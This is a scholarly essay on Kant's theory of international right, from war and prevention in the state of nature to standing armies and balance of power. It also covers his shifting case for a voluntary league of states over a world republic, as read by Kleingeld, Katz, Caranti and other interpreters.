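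Hobbes also thought that rulers live in a condition of war with one another. In *Leviathan* (1651) he compares them to gladiators, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in neighboring states. But he thought this war mattered less than the war among individuals, because rulers protect their subjects' industry and so prevent the misery of the natural condition. Kant's argument does not depend on misery. On Hobbes's account, two prosperous and well-defended states that never fight have little reason to change anything, but on Kant's they have a duty to, because what belongs to each still depends on what the other chooses to respect.

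### How a neighbour does harm by being there

In a note at 8:349, Kant considers the objection that I may treat someone as an enemy only if he has actively injured me. He agrees, provided that we both live in a civil condition, because the authority over both of us then gives me security against him. Outside it, a person or a people "harms me through this very state by existing next to me". The lawlessness of his condition harms me even if he does nothing. I may therefore require him either to enter a common civil condition with me or to leave my vicinity. At 8:354 Kant applies this to states, which harm one another simply by being close together. He says each state can and ought to ask the others to join it under a constitution that secures everybody's rights.

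Odd as it sounds, my neighbour harms me in this sense even while he is asleep. Like the kind master of the well-fed slave, he could change his mind, and my right to the land should not depend on his choosing well. He is equally exposed to my choices, so we harm each other to the same extent. One might reply that nobody is at fault for a harm that everybody does to everybody without acting. Kant could accept that, since the harm entitles me to make a demand, not to seek compensation or revenge. My neighbour can meet this demand without losing anything he has a right to, and he is at fault if he refuses.

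The two options suit individuals better than states. A herdsman can move on, but a state cannot take its territory elsewhere. At most it can cut off contact, and Kant praises China and Japan for restricting European traders after they saw how such guests behaved (8:359). Cutting off contact is hard across a land border, so most neighbouring states have only the first option, and it matters how hard one state may press another to take it. Shell prefers to translate Kant's verb at 8:354 (*fordern*) as "ask" rather than "demand", because Kant insists elsewhere that the federation is voluntary. The note at 8:349 is harsher, since it allows a state to treat a neighbour who refuses as an enemy.

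### What states may do while the condition lasts

Someone who thinks a neighbour has encroached on his land can sue, but a state can't sue another state. Kant infers in §56 that war is the permitted way for a state to pursue its rights. A state may act when it regards itself as injured, even if others disagree, because nobody else has the standing to decide.

Kant limits this permission with rules. A state should seek satisfaction peacefully before it retaliates, and it should declare war, since the two sides must agree, in something like a contract, to pursue their rights this way. Its citizens must consent through their representatives to each particular war (§55). Kant mocks the opposing view that a ruler may use up his subjects as a farmer uses up his potatoes, because there would be fewer of them without the state. He rules out wars of extermination and subjugation. He also forbids the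 use of poisoners and assassins, because nobody could trust an enemy who used them enough to make peace afterwards (§57). A war of punishment is impossible, since only a superior can punish and no state is another's superior. For the same reason, the victor may not charge the loser for the cost of the war, since that would amount to convicting the loser of starting it unjustly (§58). Whatever a state gains or keeps by war is only provisionally its own (§61).

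Most commentators had denied that Kant was a just war theorist. Orend (1999), in *Kant's Just War Theory*, blames their habit of relying mainly on *Toward Perpetual Peace* and reconstructs the argument from the later book. On his reading, states have rights, which protect the rights of their citizens, and may take reliable measures to secure them. No international authority can do this for them, and armed force is their most effective means, at least as a last resort. States may therefore use force against a serious violation of their rights.

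Orend's version also lets the injured state fight to punish the violator, which §57 excludes. Shell accepts that Kant is a just war theorist of a kind but thinks the ban on punishment sets him apart from the older tradition. Augustine and Thomas Aquinas required punitive intent. For Kant, a war can be permissible, but it cannot enforce a verdict, because none has been given.

### Prevention and the rising power

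In §56, Kant says that a state may go to war over two kinds of threat as well as over an injury. If a state begins to arm, its neighbour acquires a right of prevention. If a state becomes fearsomely powerful by acquiring territory, this wrongs a weaker state even before the stronger has done anything to it, and in the state of nature an attack on the stronger is legitimate.

Present-day law is much stricter. According to Rigstad's (2015) review of *The Ethics of Preventive War*, war is illegal except as a defence against aggression that is under way or imminent. Orend brings Kant close to this standard by supposing that he meant a credible and imminent threat of attack. That may be fair to the first kind of threat, although troops in training are a much less immediate threat than troops at the border. It does not fit the second, because a state that has inherited two provinces isn't about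 to attack anyone, and Kant says explicitly that the wrong precedes any action. Shell's judgment that Kant is less averse to pre-emptive war than people suppose is closer to the text here.

Two years earlier he had apparently said the opposite. The second appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace* contains a test of public right, under which an action that affects other people's rights is unjust if its maxim, the principle on which the agent acts, is incompatible with publicity (8:381). Kant reasons that if I have to hide my plan because everybody would resist it, they would resist because it threatens them all with injustice. He then asks whether weaker states may join in attacking a neighbour that has grown formidable but has not yet offended them (8:384). He answers that if they announced this principle, the greater power would strike first, and their alliance would be weak against a state that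 knew how to divide its opponents. Making the maxim public would defeat its purpose, so the maxim is unjust.

The two passages concern different conditions. This explains the difference between them better than a change of mind, which is possible but which Kant doesn't mention. §56 explicitly concerns what is legitimate in the state of nature. Before Kant applies the test of publicity to states, he says that international right makes sense only if there is already some sort of juridical condition between them, and that this can be a free association to keep the peace (8:383). So his question about the rising power concerns states that have bound themselves in such an association, or mean to. Before that, an attack on the rising power does it no wrong that it could complain about, but states that want to live under common laws cannot make such attacks their policy.

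This removes the outright contradiction, though some strain remains. Kant applies the test to all actions that affect other people's rights, not only those of league members. He also condemns, at 8:385, politicians who invent evil aims for other states, or calculate that those states are likely to become predominant, and treat this as a legal ground for undermining them. This is very close to the reasoning that §56 allows to the weaker neighbour. The test also favours the strong. Kant admits that a maxim can survive publicity without being just, since whoever has decisive power doesn't need secrecy. A weak state that plans to strike a rising one has to keep its plan secret, but a dominant state could announce that it will strike any rival that comes near its strength. The announcement might even help it, so the test does not show that this policy is unjust.

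### Standing armies, and two states that only defend themselves

In the third preliminary article of *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant calls for the gradual abolition of standing armies because they start arms races (8:345). A standing army threatens other states by being ready to fight at any time, and they respond by trying to outnumber it, without limit. Eventually the cost of peace becomes more oppressive than a short war, and states attack to rid themselves of the burden. Kant adds that hiring men to kill and be killed uses them as machines, but he does not object to citizens training voluntarily from time to time to defend their country.

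Kant thinks hoarded treasure would have the same effect, and would even force other states to attack first, if they could easily tell how rich a state is. So for him, an arms race requires rivals who can see what the others have. Political scientists have called this sort of spiral a security dilemma since the 1950s, but they more often blame it on uncertainty.

Suppose that two neighbours, North and South, each have 50,000 soldiers, and neither wants anything that belongs to the other. Generals in both countries advise that a safe defence takes six soldiers for every five across the border. North recruits up to 60,000. South now feels exposed and goes to 72,000, so North needs 86,400 and South 103,680. After three more steps North has about 179,000. If a soldier costs 100 thalers a year, North's annual bill has risen from 5 million to nearly 18 million thalers. Even a minister who does not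 want war, but reckons that a short one would cost 30 million, can now show that two more years of peace will cost more.

The generals' rule has no stopping point, because two armies cannot each be a fifth larger than the other. If both sides had been content with equal numbers, they would have stayed at 50,000 and there would have been no race. Their condition would still have been lawless, because there would have been no one to decide their next dispute. The race makes that condition more dangerous.

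Under §56, South acquired a right of prevention when North began to recruit, and North acquired one when South replied. Each says that its own soldiers are for defence and that the other's are preparation for war, and each may be sincere. If either attacks, the other cannot show that it has been done an injustice. Better information would not fully solve the problem. Even if inspectors counted every barracks and truthfully reported that neither government had any hostile plan, the two could still disagree about whether a new fortress on the river is defensive, or whether reservists count as soldiers, and neither would have to accept the other's answer.

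Kant also does not expect North to disband its army while South keeps one. The article on standing armies is one of those he allows states to carry out gradually (8:347), and nobody in a state of nature is obliged to show restraint unless others guarantee the same in return. He thinks the two states do wrong if they prefer their present condition to accepting a common law. If North sincerely proposes a court and South refuses, North still has an army and lives in the lawless condition, but it no longer commits this wrong, because it wants to leave.

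### Why a balance of power is not enough

The eighteenth-century remedy for such rivalries was a balance of power, in which states arm and make alliances so that none can dominate the rest. Kant recognises a right to such a balance, which he derives in §56 from the wrong that a menacing neighbour does by its size alone. But in *Theory and Practice* he dismisses the hope of lasting peace by this means as a fantasy (8:312). He compares it to a house in a story by Jonathan Swift, which the architect built so perfectly according to the laws of equilibrium that it fell down when a sparrow landed on it.

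Every state has to judge for itself whether the balance still holds. Kant counts three kinds of power, armies, alliances and money, and thinks money may be the most reliable tool of war, although it is the hardest to estimate (8:345). There is no common unit for comparing 20,000 soldiers with a treaty or a loan. South may therefore think that a new alliance restores the balance while North thinks that it destroys it, and there is no judge to settle this dispute either. When a state concludes that the balance has tipped, the way to restore it is to arm or attack, possibly against a neighbour that has only inherited a province. A balance of power is thus a way for states to act within a condition of war.

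Some balances of power last for decades, and a Hobbesian could reasonably ask what more anybody wants. Kant objects that a balance gives each state a motive not to attack and nothing more. Nobody has determined whether the pass belongs to North or South, and North leaves it alone only because an attack would do North too much damage. That reason disappears if North's army improves or South's ally changes sides.

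### The unjust enemy

In 1795 Kant wrote that neither side in a war can declare the other an unjust enemy, because that would take a judge's verdict (8:346–347). Yet §60 of the *Doctrine of Right* is about the rights of a state against an unjust enemy. Kant defines it as one whose publicly expressed will, in word or deed, reveals a maxim that would make peace among nations impossible if everyone followed it. His example is the violation of public treaties. Such violations threaten the freedom of all nations, which therefore have reason to unite and deprive the offender of the power to repeat them.

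The definition partly avoids the need for a judge. Deciding who owns the pass would require weighing the merits of each side's claim, but seeing that no treaty could exist if everybody broke them at will requires knowing only what the offender has openly said or done. Treaties matter especially here because they are the nearest thing states have to public law, and any common constitution would have to begin with one. But states still have to apply the definition themselves, and they may disagree about whether a treaty has lapsed or been broken.

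This matters because the right against an unjust enemy is extensive. As Shell explains, Kant limits the kinds of means an injured state may use but not how far it may use them. The war is for self-preservation, and each state decides for itself what that requires. But Kant, whose own king had joined in partitioning Poland in 1793 and 1795, forbids the victors to divide up the defeated country, because its people cannot lose their original right to form a commonwealth. The victors may have them adopt a new constitution less favorable to war.

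Kant then says that the expression "an unjust enemy in the state of nature" is redundant, because injustice already marks that whole condition. If an enemy were just, I would wrong him by resisting, and so he could not be my enemy at all. Kant's definition of an unjust enemy covers much more than treaty-breakers. North and South have broken no promises and want none of each other's land, but if every state insisted, as their generals do, on a larger army than its neighbour's, the state of nature would never end. A treaty-breaker is worse because it also destroys the means by which other states might leave the state of nature.

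## League, state of nations and universal monarchy in Kant's texts

North and South, the two neighbours with growing armies and no judge between them, ought to leave the state of nature. Between 1784 and 1797, Kant gave several answers about what such states should enter instead, and his vocabulary changed with his answers.

### Four institutions and an ambiguous word

In a league (*Völkerbund*), North and South promise to keep the peace and to settle their quarrels without fighting. Either may leave, and the league cannot enforce any law against them. In a state of nations (*Völkerstaat*), they remain two states with their own governments, but both submit to common public laws, and a common authority can enforce a ruling about the mountain pass. Kant imagines such a state growing to include all the peoples of the earth, and calls the result a world republic. A universal monarchy also puts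 the earth under one authority, but it arises when a single power absorbs the others. If North conquers South and then every other state, no states remain for it to quarrel with, and South no longer exists as a state.

A world republic and a universal monarchy would both end war between states, so they are easy to confuse. Kleingeld complains in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) that many commentators read Kant's attacks on universal monarchy as attacks on every kind of world government.

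Kleingeld points out that Kant uses the German word *Bund* both for a loose association and for a union with the power to enforce its laws. English translators have to choose between "league", which suggests the first, and "federation", which suggests the second. "Peoples" is also misleading, because Kant means peoples organised as states. He remarks that the usual German name for international law, the right of peoples, ought to be the right of states (6:343).

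### The united power of 1784

In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant argues that the unsociability that forced individuals into states also sets states against each other. He thinks nature uses their wars, constant arming and eventual exhaustion to bring them, after some inadequate first attempts, into a league of nations with real power. In this league, even the smallest state could rely for its security on "a united power" that follows the laws of the states' united will (8:24), instead of on its own strength or verdicts. Kant also thinks justice within states depends on this step, because states that spend everything on expansion neglect their citizens' education.

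Kant considered opposition between states healthy in itself, and he already worried that the vitality of mankind might fall asleep in a condition of general security (8:26). But he thought the league would keep enough balance between its members to limit this danger.

Kant names the Abbé de Saint-Pierre as a predecessor. In 1713 Saint-Pierre proposed that the Christian rulers of Europe set up a permanent senate and a court of arbitration, backed by an international army. Kleingeld (2006), in *Kant's Theory of Peace*, concludes that Kant too wanted a federation with coercive powers in the 1780s, but moved away from Saint-Pierre's position in the 1790s.

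Katz (2018), in *Kant's 'Bund'*, replies that even the federation of 1784 was meant to be voluntary. He argues that the word *Bund* proves nothing because it is ambiguous, and that Kant could mention Saint-Pierre without adopting his whole plan. His main argument is that Kant's essay concerns teleology, the ends toward which nature drives the human species, and that such ends are not duties. Nature also uses human violence, yet nobody ought to be violent. States may therefore pass through a coercive federation like Saint-Pierre's on their way to the voluntary congress that they ought to create. Katz finds this congress in the essay's Eighth Thesis, where Kant says that nature's hidden plan is to produce a constitution that is perfect both internally and externally. If Katz is right, Kant held the same view from 1784 to 1797.

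Katz is right that a forecast does not amount to a duty. But Kant says that nature finally brings states to what they could have learned from reason at the beginning, so he presents the united power as reasonable as well as likely. He introduces the Eighth Thesis as a corollary of the Seventh, where the united power appears, so it is hard to read the Eighth as describing a different institution. He also puts the weaker arrangements first and the united power last, the reverse of the order Katz needs. The evidence favours Kleingeld on this point.

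### Laws backed by power, and the fear of a single head

Nine years later, in *Theory and Practice*, Kant still reasons from the analogy between states and individuals. Just as violence brought people into a civil condition, he writes, constant wars must eventually bring states into a cosmopolitan constitution, even against their will (8:310). Two pages later, he says the only remedy for the danger of war is a right of nations based on public laws backed by power, to which every state would have to submit. Laschet, in *The Law of Nations and the Problem of Supranational Coercion in Kant*, cites this as an unequivocal statement of the position that consistency required Kant to take.

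Between these two statements, Kant worries that a general peace could be even more dangerous to freedom than war, because states that grew too large have ended in terrible despotism (8:311). If so, he says, necessity must instead push states into a federation without a single head, under a right of nations that they have agreed on together. He does not explain whether the public laws backed by power would belong to this federation or to the commonwealth that he has just called dangerous. Readers who think he favours a world state and readers who think he favours a league can therefore both cite these adjoining pages.

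Kant anticipates the objection that states will never submit to coercive laws, and that a universal state of nations sounds good only in the theories of Saint-Pierre or Rousseau. He replies that he puts his trust in the theory, since it starts from how people and states ought to behave (8:313).

In his book on religion, also from 1793, Kant hopes for a perpetual peace based on a league of peoples that forms a world republic. In a note, he calls universal monarchy a monster. He says every state strives for it, but a state that has swallowed its neighbours falls apart into smaller states, which begin the same game again instead of forming a republic of free confederated peoples (6:34). In the 1793 texts, then, Kant uses *Bund* for something with republican institutions, and he fears empire.

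### "Therein would lie a contradiction"

The second definitive article of *Toward Perpetual Peace* bases international right on a "federalism of free states" (8:354). Kant writes that states ought to ask each other to join a common constitution, which would make them a league of peoples but not necessarily a state of peoples. He sees a contradiction in a state of peoples. In every state a superior makes laws and a subject obeys them, and many peoples in one state would make up a single people, but his topic is the right of several peoples in relation to each other, insofar as they are different states and should not fuse into one.

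In H. B. Nisbet's widely used English translation, Kant says that the idea of an international state is contradictory. On this reading, a state is sovereign by definition, so a state that obeyed a higher one would no longer be a state. Kleingeld instead takes Kant to mean that a state of nations contradicts the presupposition that international right concerns several states. In a single world state there would be no international right, much as a landowner who had bought out all his neighbours would have no boundary disputes. She adds that if the idea were self-contradictory, Kant would hardly have gone on to complain that states do not want it.

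Her reading fits the sentence better, but it leaves Kant with a weak argument, which Laschet calls circular. If a single world law kept the peace better than a law between states, there would be no need to regret that the law between states no longer had separate states to govern. The important claim is that states *should not* fuse, and Kant does not defend it until 8:367, where he compares the present state of war with universal monarchy.

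Kant says there that even the state of war is better than the merging of all states under one power that has outgrown the rest, because laws lose force as a government's territory expands, and a "soulless despotism" first destroys the seeds of good and then collapses into anarchy. Every ruler would like to secure peace by ruling the world, but nature prevents this by dividing peoples through language and religion. These differences at first give them pretexts for war. As culture advances, they come to agree more on principles, and this leads to a peace that rests on lively competition among them, unlike the peace a despot brings by exhausting everybody.

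### States that have "outgrown" coercion

Kant next explains why the rule that individuals must leave the lawless condition does not simply carry over to states (8:355–356). He argues that states already have an internal legal constitution and so have "outgrown" the coercion by which others might subject them to a wider one, according to those others' conception of right. In a draft he says more plainly that states may resist being forced into a state of nations because public law already exists within them, whereas none exists among individuals in the state of nature (23:168).

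Kant does not release states from the duty to leave the state of nature, though the start of the sentence, read alone, seems to. In the next sentence he makes peace an immediate duty, and in 1797 he repeats that neighbouring states must leave the state of nature. The explanation in brackets limits the exemption to coercion. South has a duty to join North under a common constitution, but North has no right to invade to make it join, although Anna may force Bruno into a civil condition with her. Lebovitz (2014), in *The Battlefield of Metaphysics*, reads the passage the same way. He says that states cannot be "dragooned" into a world order, but that a world body could still have coercive authority over them.

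Two difficulties remain. First, Kant speaks of a legal constitution, not a republican one, so a despot's state has apparently outgrown coercion as well. Second, South's legal order, however good, does not settle who owns the pass. The law inside South can explain why forcing it to join might destroy something valuable, but not how its dispute with North is to end without a common judge.

### The "negative surrogate"

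Kant uses the word "surrogate" twice, and the first use gets less attention. At 8:356 he imagines a state that declares that there shall be no war between itself and others, although it acknowledges no superior legislative power to secure its rights. He cannot see what its confidence in its rights could rest on except a surrogate for the civil compact, namely a free federalism, which reason "must necessarily connect" with the idea of international right. Here reason requires the league, whose purpose is to end all wars for good and to protect its members' freedom without subjecting them to public laws and coercion. If a powerful and enlightened people formed a republic, other states could join with it, and the league would gradually spread.

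A page later, Kant treats the league as second best. He writes that reason leaves states the same way out of the state of nature as individuals, which is to form a state of nations under public coercive laws. But states do not want this, given their idea of international right, so they reject in practice what is correct in theory. If all is not to be lost, the positive idea of a world republic must give way to the "negative surrogate" of a lasting and expanding league (8:357).

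The league is negative because it holds back hostility, which may break out again at any time, but does not establish the laws, court and enforcement that would settle what belongs to whom. Kant writes in the present tense that states do not want a world republic, and he doesn't say that they never will. He also doesn't excuse them. In a note, he proposes that after a war a nation should follow its festival of thanksgiving with a day of repentance, to ask heaven's forgiveness for the sin of refusing a legal constitution among states and relying proudly on war.

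### The congress at The Hague

Kant's league is more modest and more clearly defined in the *Doctrine of Right*. According to §54, states need an alliance to protect each other from outside attack, without interfering in each other's internal conflicts. The alliance has no sovereign power, and any member may renounce it at any time, so the members must renew it from time to time.

In §61 Kant again starts from the stronger ideal, a universal union of states analogous to the union by which a people becomes a state. Only such a union could make conclusive what states have acquired by war. He then raises a new obstacle, which is that nobody could govern a union that covered too much of the earth, or protect its members. If several unions shared the earth, they would be at war with one another, as single states are now. Perpetual peace, the final goal of the whole right of nations, is therefore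 an idea that states cannot achieve. But they can approach it continually by forming associations that serve it, and they have a duty to do so.

Kant calls his proposed association a permanent congress of states, which any neighbour may join. His model is the assembly of the States General at The Hague in the first half of the eighteenth century. Most of the courts of Europe, and even the smallest republics, brought their complaints about each other's hostilities there, so one could think of Europe as a single federated state which the parties had accepted as their umpire. Afterwards, he says, the right of nations survived only in books. Lebovitz adds another model from lectures of 1784–85, in which Kant praised the Diet at Regensburg, the assembly of the Holy Roman Empire, for settling disputes peacefully.

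Kant contrasts this congress of states, which its members may dissolve whenever they like, with the United States of America, whose union rests on a constitution and is therefore indissoluble. Still, he claims that only such a congress can realise the idea of a public right of nations, in which states settle their disputes by a civil process, as if by a lawsuit, rather than by war. The comparison is imperfect, because a defendant in a real lawsuit cannot dissolve the court. Lebovitz attributes to Kant a sovereign world court that arbitrates decisively while leaving states free to compete. The lawsuit comparison fits this reading, but "sovereign" is an odd word for a court that its members can dissolve.

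Near the end of the book, Kant recommends working for whatever constitution seems best suited to ending war, "mayhap Republicanism in all States, together and separately" in Hastie's translation (6:354). Laschet takes this to show that states should be republican collectively as well as individually, which would mean a world republic. The phrase may not support that reading, since the German idiom, *samt und sonders*, often just means "one and all".

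### What each objection would rule out

Kant's four objections to a world state have very different consequences. The unwillingness of states, if it is a good reason at all, counts only against founding a state of nations while they remain unwilling. It does not count against the world republic as an aim.

If a state composed of states were incoherent, nobody could found one, even with everyone's consent, and Kant's other objections to it would be superfluous. On Kleingeld's reading, the alleged contradiction shows only that a law *between* states cannot be based on an institution that leaves just one state. North and South could still decide to have that institution and a different kind of law.

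Despotism is a reason against universal monarchy, whoever founds it and however peaceful it is. How strongly it counts against a world republic, which would divide its powers like any other republic, depends on how much that republic governs. If a federal authority dealt only with disputes between its members and left schools, taxes and criminal law to them, its laws wouldn't have to stretch over the earth in the way Kant feared. But his premise that laws weaken with distance applies to some extent to any large government, and two years later he also used it against a union of states.

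The size argument of 1797 applies most widely, because it would rule out a government of the whole earth even if it were federal, republican and universally popular. It would still permit a state of nations in one region, although Kant warns that several of these would face each other in a state of war. But it also depends most on circumstances. Kevin Dodson has answered it by pointing to technological developments since Kant's time. Laschet thinks that Kant's empirical objections deserve more respect, because the facts behind them change slowly, if at all. The argument is also a problem for the league, whose members promise under §54 to defend each other, because their armies would have to travel as far as a world republic's.

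The claim that states have outgrown coercion restricts only how a state of nations may come about. It would be compatible with one that every member had joined freely.

### The charge of inconsistency

Most critics have concluded that Kant should have asked for more than a league. Jürgen Habermas, in an essay for the bicentenary of *Toward Perpetual Peace*, argued that a permanent federation that leaves its members' sovereignty intact is inconsistent, because nothing binds the governments to it. Allen Wood thinks that the argument of *Toward Perpetual Peace* seems to require a state of states, and he finds Kant's account full of perplexities. According to Kleingeld, Thomas Pogge calls Kant's position "extremely unsettled" and says that Kant tries one argument after another to escape a world state to which his theory commits him. Otfried Höffe calls the league a legal solution without security.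 Kant's theory of the state requires an impartial third party with enough power to settle disputes, and the league is not one.

Dodson objects that in the surrogate passage Kant lets judgments about what is realistic in the near future override justice, a weakness Kant often warned others against. *Theory and Practice* (1793) strengthens this criticism, because there Kant considers the objection that states will never submit to coercive laws and sides with theory. In 1795 he reports that states do not want to submit, and recommends a league. This looks odd given his own example of the debt, since a debtor who does not want to pay still owes the full amount.

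Another objection is practical. The publicist Friedrich Gentz argued in 1800 that states will honour a free treaty only as long as none of them has both the will and the power to break it, and that during that time they would have had peace without the treaty. Dodson similarly asks how a state could count on the united power of a league whose members may excuse themselves from helping.

Strictly speaking, Kant does not contradict himself by calling a world republic right and recommending a league while the republic is out of reach. The duty to form a republic also remains, as his proposed day of repentance shows. It is harder to explain why nobody may enforce that duty. Anna may compel Bruno to enter a civil condition against his will, and Kant would not let her settle for a surrogate just because Bruno dislikes courts. If the same principle covers states, their unwillingness should not matter.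 A defender of Kant must either find a difference between states and persons that makes a state's unwillingness count, or deny that Kant ultimately ruled out compelling states. Kleingeld takes the league for a first step toward a voluntary world federation, Byrd and Hruschka think that by 1797 states may compel each other, and Ripstein argues that states need a court but no world government.

*International Right and Kant's World-Federation* argues that the league is Kant's final position, and interprets it as a world legislature and court without an executive. Such a league could determine what belongs to each state but could not make any state comply. The best evidence is a passage near the end of *Toward Perpetual Peace*, where Kant calls a federative condition aimed at avoiding war the only rightful condition compatible with the freedom of states (8:385). But he also says that members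 of the league do not subject themselves to public laws (8:356), so it is unclear what a legislature would do for them. The passage at 8:385 is a real problem for anyone who thinks Kant wanted only a world republic, but it does not show that the league is a legislature.

### Two aims that pull against each other

In *The Kantian Federation*, Caranti traces the difficulty to two of Kant's aims. Kant needed an international institution with coercive powers, because nothing else can guarantee peace, but he also needed to keep it from eroding the sovereignty of states too far. The first aim prevailed in the 1780s, but by 1795 the second had become stronger. Caranti sorts the arguments for the league into empirical, logical and moral ones, and considers the moral one the best. It starts from the idea that a state is a moral person whose standing rests on the freedom of its citizens.

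Habermas, Pogge, Höffe and Kleingeld all propose, in different ways, a stronger league or a minimal world republic. The usual proposal is to divide sovereignty, so that South would hand over its disputes with other states but still run its own affairs. Laschet finds it odd that Kant never considered this, since individuals give up some of their liberty to a state without losing their autonomy. Caranti answers that Kant had good reason to avoid this compromise, because the power that matters for peace is the power to use force against outsiders, and a state that shares this power is no longer sovereign. South might still control its schools, but it would not be independent if it could neither decide to defend the pass nor refuse to give it up.

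The whole dispute probably depends on this point, and Kant's texts support both sides. At 8:357 he describes the freedom that states would give up as savage and lawless, like the freedom individuals give up when they enter a state. Nobody thinks that Anna stopped being a person when she gave up fighting for her tree. At 8:354, however, he insists that peoples under a common legislator would make up one people, so the comparison with Anna fails.

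Caranti accepts that, on his reading, a league never quite ends the international state of nature, and states will always need Kant's preliminary rules against secret reservations in treaties, standing armies and the like. He also believes Kant kept hoping that states might one day voluntarily dissolve themselves into a larger institution, but he finds it unclear how they could do so without violating the rights of citizens who object. If a majority in South voted to join a world republic, the minority would come under a new sovereign that it had refused, and Kant never says whether the majority may decide this for it.

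## Kleingeld: a voluntary league now, a world federation as the goal

Kant's critics ask why Anna may force Bruno to submit to a common court, while North must settle for a league if South refuses to submit to one. Kleingeld thinks Kant's position is consistent if we distinguish the goal from the way to reach it. On her reading, the goal is a state of nations with enforceable laws, but states should start with a voluntary league because nobody may force them into anything stronger.

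Kleingeld blames the confusion on the standard view that Kant wanted the league and rejected a world federation as dangerous, unrealistic and incoherent. The philosophers John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas both accepted this view, but Rawls followed Kant while Habermas tried to correct him. A few scholars made the opposite mistake of denying that Kant really favoured the league at all. Kleingeld's own reading dates back at least to 1796, when the philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, reviewing *Toward Perpetual Peace*, took the league for an intermediate stage on the way to a state of nations.

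### Why Anna may force Bruno but North may not force South

Anna and Bruno live under no public law before they form a state, so even a bad state is an improvement. Kant holds that a legal order that only partly accords with right is better than none (8:373). The strongest neighbour will probably write the first laws to suit himself, but a despotism can turn into a republic. Kant expects self-interest to encourage this change, since he thinks even a people of devils could set up a good state if they had enough understanding (8:366).

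Unlike Bruno, North and South already have public law inside their borders. If states could force each other into a federation, the strongest state or group of states would set the terms, and there is no reason to think that the strongest are the most just. If South is a republic with an elected legislature and North is an absolute monarchy with twice as many soldiers, a federation on North's terms could abolish South's legislature.

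This danger cannot be Kant's only reason for opposing coercion. Suppose that North is the republic and South the monarchy. Forcing South to join would then probably give its people more freedom, but Kant still opposes it. Kleingeld therefore looks for the reason in Kant's idea of a state, which is ideally a union of people who live under laws they give themselves. A citizen of such a state gives up his lawless freedom but loses nothing by it, because the laws he obeys come from his own legislating will (6:316). Kleingeld calls this political autonomy. People in the state of nature do not have it yet, so forcing them into a state does not violate it. A people organised as a state does have it, and another state that imposes a constitution on that people, however good, takes the decision out of its hands.

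Kleingeld finds this thought in the sentence about states having outgrown coercion (8:355–356). Kant objects there that others would subject a state to a wider constitution according to *their* conception of right, and he mentions no risks.

In her chapter on Kant's theory of peace, Kleingeld argues that even a people with a brutal ruler should not be forced into a federation of republics, even if it would be better off there. She compares this to a state that dissolves an abused spouse's marriage at the victim's request, then imposes a new marriage to somebody with a reputation for justice. The new spouse may be a great improvement, but the state has treated the victim as a person who can't choose. Similarly, a people may want to get rid of its despot without wanting to join a particular federation, and it may want above all to have a say. Forcing it to join for its own good is paternalism,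 which Kant condemns in governments.

### Cloots and a world republic by conquest

Kant's contemporary Anacharsis Cloots (1755–1794) drew the opposite conclusion from similar premises. Cloots, a Prussian baron who gave up his title and became a leading Jacobin, complained that nobody had thought to ask "Why is there more than one state?" Kleingeld (2011) reconstructs his argument in *Kant and Cloots on global peace*, a chapter of her book *Kant and Cosmopolitanism*. People submit to a state because they cannot be secure without one. But if there are many states, each is exposed to war with the others, so its citizens are still insecure. The state of nature persists between states, so anyone who takes the social contract seriously should want a single republic of all human beings.

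Cloots did not think a federation would help, because nobody could make its members obey if they kept their sovereignty, and they would no longer be states if they gave it up. When French armies conquered Belgium, a rival party wanted to make it a federated republic, but Cloots wanted France to absorb it, hoping that France would grow until it covered the earth. The neighbouring peoples did not greet the French as liberators. Cloots concluded that despotism had impaired their judgment, so France would have to free them against their will and educate them afterwards. The revolutionaries, who had become suspicious of foreigners, guillotined him in March 1794.

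Kleingeld (2006), in *Defending the Plurality of States*, answers him with a story. Some friends leave the state of nature and found state X. They tell everyone nearby to join them or leave them alone, and some people go off into the woods. Later the woods become crowded and dangerous, and the people there found state Y. They may also prefer its laws to X's. As long as X and Y have no contact, neither has to do anything about the other. Once they begin to interact, they ought to leave the state of nature between them, but X may not send soldiers to bring Y into a federation or a world republic, because the people of Y have already organised themselves under their own laws.

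Cloots imagined all of humanity leaving the state of nature together, by one decision. If that had happened, dividing into separate states would have been a senseless mistake. But states formed at different times and places, before anyone could decide for the whole earth. Kleingeld admits that the story is stylised and that real history resembles it only slightly.

The story shows that there can be several states without anybody having made a mistake. It applies less well to the many states that conquerors put together. It also doesn't settle how long Y may hold out once the two share a border, although Kleingeld agrees that Y has a duty to join a league and may not ignore X.

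Kleingeld thinks the French wars may also explain why Kant gave up his 1784 proposal for a coercive federation, since he had watched a republic incorporate unwilling neighbours. The Dutch, however, at first welcomed the French in early 1795, and she suggests that Kant had cases like theirs in mind when he hoped that other states would gather around a powerful and enlightened republic (8:356).

Most critics who say Kant should treat states exactly like individuals do not do so themselves, since they let states join and leave as they please. Thomas Carson is more consistent. In a 1988 essay on what Kant should have said, he argues that a world government needs neither democracy nor general consent, and that it would be enough for the great powers, or the nuclear powers, to agree on one and compel all other countries to join. Kleingeld quotes this as a warning, because citizens of the compelled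 countries would have no political autonomy left and the world state would be despotic from the start.

### Reading the surrogate passage again

On the usual reading of the surrogate passage (8:357), Kant lowers the standard because states won't meet it. Kleingeld instead treats their unwillingness as morally significant. Nobody may coerce a state into a world federation, so the federation cannot rightfully exist until states want it. Until then, it can do nothing to hold back war, but a league can. On this reading, Kant is explaining how to begin leaving the state of nature, and he never says that states should give up the idea of a world federation.

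On this reading, it does not matter why a state refuses. A republic that fears for its constitution and a vain king attached to his sovereignty have the same protection against force, though Kant disapproves of the king and thinks both ought to join the league.

Other passages support her reading. Kant hopes that relations between distant parts of the world will become publicly lawful and so bring humanity closer to a cosmopolitan constitution (8:358). He has already said that the league has no public laws, so he must be thinking of something beyond it. He also says right requires a state to unite with other states to settle their conflicts lawfully (8:379). In his book on religion, he calls a *premature* fusion of states harmful because it comes before people have become morally better (6:123).

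On Kleingeld's reading, the alleged contradiction at 8:354 does not rule out a world federation, because it lies between a single world state and a law meant for several states, not in the idea of a state of nations. Kant also mentions the union of the American states (6:351) without criticising it, although those states gave up their external sovereignty.

That last passage is a problem for Kleingeld too, because Kant says there that only a congress its members can dissolve can realise the idea of a public right of nations. Katz relies on it to argue that the union of states must be voluntary. But Kleingeld's account of the contradiction suggests an answer. A right of nations needs separate nations, so the congress may be the best form that international right can take, while a federation would replace international right with something better. Kant does not say this himself, but on the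 previous page he says that only a universal union of states could make their rights conclusive.

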